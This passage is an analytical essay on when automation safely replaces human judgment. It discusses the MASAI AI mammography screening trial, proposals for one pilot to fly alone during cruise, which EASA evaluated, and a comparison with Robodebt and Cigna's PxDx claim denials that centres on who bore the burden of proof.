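The press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes a 12% reduction in later diagnoses to AI. The trial does not establish this, because the two rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. A rough calculation gives a plausible range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and they did. The improvement in the share of cancers found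 is better supported (p = 0.031), and it came without more false alarms.

These results can be reconciled with the experiment in which radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions on mammograms. The researchers planted the errors in that experiment, whereas MASAI used the software as it normally performs. MASAI's results already include the effect of any deference by the radiologists, because the trial tested the software, the threshold and the readers together, as a hospital would use them.

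It did so in one country's screening programme with one AI system. A hospital with different software, or with less experienced radiologists reading alone, would need to check its own results.

### Letting AI clear images alone

The obvious next step is to have no radiologist read the images with the lowest risk scores. In a 2020 simulation on past Swedish mammograms, Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that software could have cleared the 60% of women with the lowest scores without missing any cancer that radiologists had found at screening. Clearing 80% would have missed 2.6% of those cancers. If hospitals in MASAI's position cleared 60% of women, readings would fall by more than half, from about 1.12 per woman to 0.52.

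MASAI cannot show whether software could safely handle the lowest-risk images alone, because at least one reader examined every woman's images. Its records could show how many cancers single readers found in the lowest-risk images, all of which software working alone would have missed. They could not show how much harm the delayed diagnoses would do, since some cancers would grow quickly and others would still be small at the next screening.

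Researchers could answer the question directly with a trial comparing one reader with none, but it might have to be very large. Suppose removing the reader raised interval cancers from 1.55 to 1.65 per 1,000 women screened, or 100 more per million. Researchers would need about 2.5 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A smaller trial could rule out a large increase but still miss one this small.

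Hospitals could supplement a trial by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, and by agreeing in advance how many missed cancers would bring the readers back. They would have to keep sampling for as long as they used the system, because a new scanner or a software update could distort the risk scores. A radiologist who looks at every image will eventually notice this, but if nobody looks at most images, the sample would be the main way to find out before the women became ill.

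### One pilot awake in the cruise

Airliners have two pilots at the controls. On long flights, airlines carry one or two more so the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly much of the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. According to a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), they argued that existing cockpit automation makes this possible.

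Most of the saving would come from carrying fewer pilots. A 12-hour flight uses 36 hours of pilots' time with three pilots and 24 with two, a third less. The study also reports that the manufacturers think the change could lead towards flights with only one pilot throughout. A regulator that approved the change would therefore have had to expect a later request for single-pilot flights, with the reduced crew as the new baseline.

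Cruise is the most routine part of a flight, and the autopilot does most of the flying. When something goes wrong, a pilot takes over from the automation, as operators did in the plants Bainbridge described. Under the proposal, that pilot would have spent hours monitoring displays alone, and the colleague who could help would be asleep.

EASA required the new arrangement to be as safe as the existing one. In September 2024, researchers tested crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, measuring workload, situational awareness and decision-making in normal flight and when equipment failed, according to the evaluation published by EASA. The project's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, also from EASA, covers fatigue, boredom and how long pilots stay groggy after waking. Grogginess matters because a sleeping pilot is useful as a reserve only if they can think clearly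 soon after an alarm.

The project reported in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The unresolved risks included a pilot falling ill or becoming drowsy, and the loss of a second pilot to check the first one's actions. The conclusion applied even if both pilots handled take-off and landing (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

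That headline overstates EASA's finding, which was that nobody had shown the reduced-crew proposal to be safe enough, not that it was unsafe. EASA left room for more research and for new "smart cockpit" technology. Flight experience alone could hardly settle the question. If a two-pilot flight has a one in five million chance of a fatal accident (an invented but realistic figure), airlines would need about 15 million reduced-crew flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher. A regulator could not responsibly run that test on passengers, so it has to rely on simulators and on analysing each way a crew can fail.

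Pilots' organisations opposed the idea from the start. The European Cockpit Association argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety, and that the plan would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck. Both sides have a financial interest, since pilots have jobs to protect and manufacturers would have a cheaper aircraft to sell. In another trade report, *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), AFM attributes the pause partly to union pressure and expects Airbus to continue its research. But the published reasons concern safety, and a manufacturer can answer them by building a cockpit that stays safe when the pilot is sick or sleepy.

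### What separated the tested changes from the untested ones

| | Human involvement | Evidence before the change | What stopped or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | From officers' reviews to automated debts | Pilots that nobody properly evaluated, and legal advice against it | Court cases, three years after the full launch |
| PxDx | From payment without review to denials reportedly signed in 1.2 seconds | No published error rate | Nothing yet, and the lawsuits continue |
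| MASAI | From two readers to one for most women | A randomised trial | The interval-cancer results |
| One pilot in cruise | Two pilots stayed at the controls | Simulator experiments that left serious risks unresolved | EASA's conclusion |

The cases differ most clearly in who bore the burden of proof. EASA expected those who wanted fewer pilots to show that flights would be as safe, and the Swedish researchers had to show that women with a single reader did no worse. Under Robodebt, each recipient had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. A Cigna patient had to prove that the test was necessary. When people lacked the time, documents or confidence to do this, their silence looked like agreement and they lost by default.

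Where changes were tested, someone who did not depend on the expected saving also looked at the outcomes. This was easier in medicine and aviation than it would have been in welfare. Health services record who develops cancer, and plane crashes are widely reported, but no register lists people who paid a debt they did not owe. The four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often organisations test such changes.

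DHS could have tested averaging at little cost before sending any letters. It had years of files in which officers had obtained the real pay details from employers, and running the calculation on 300 of them would have shown how often averaging produced a false debt.
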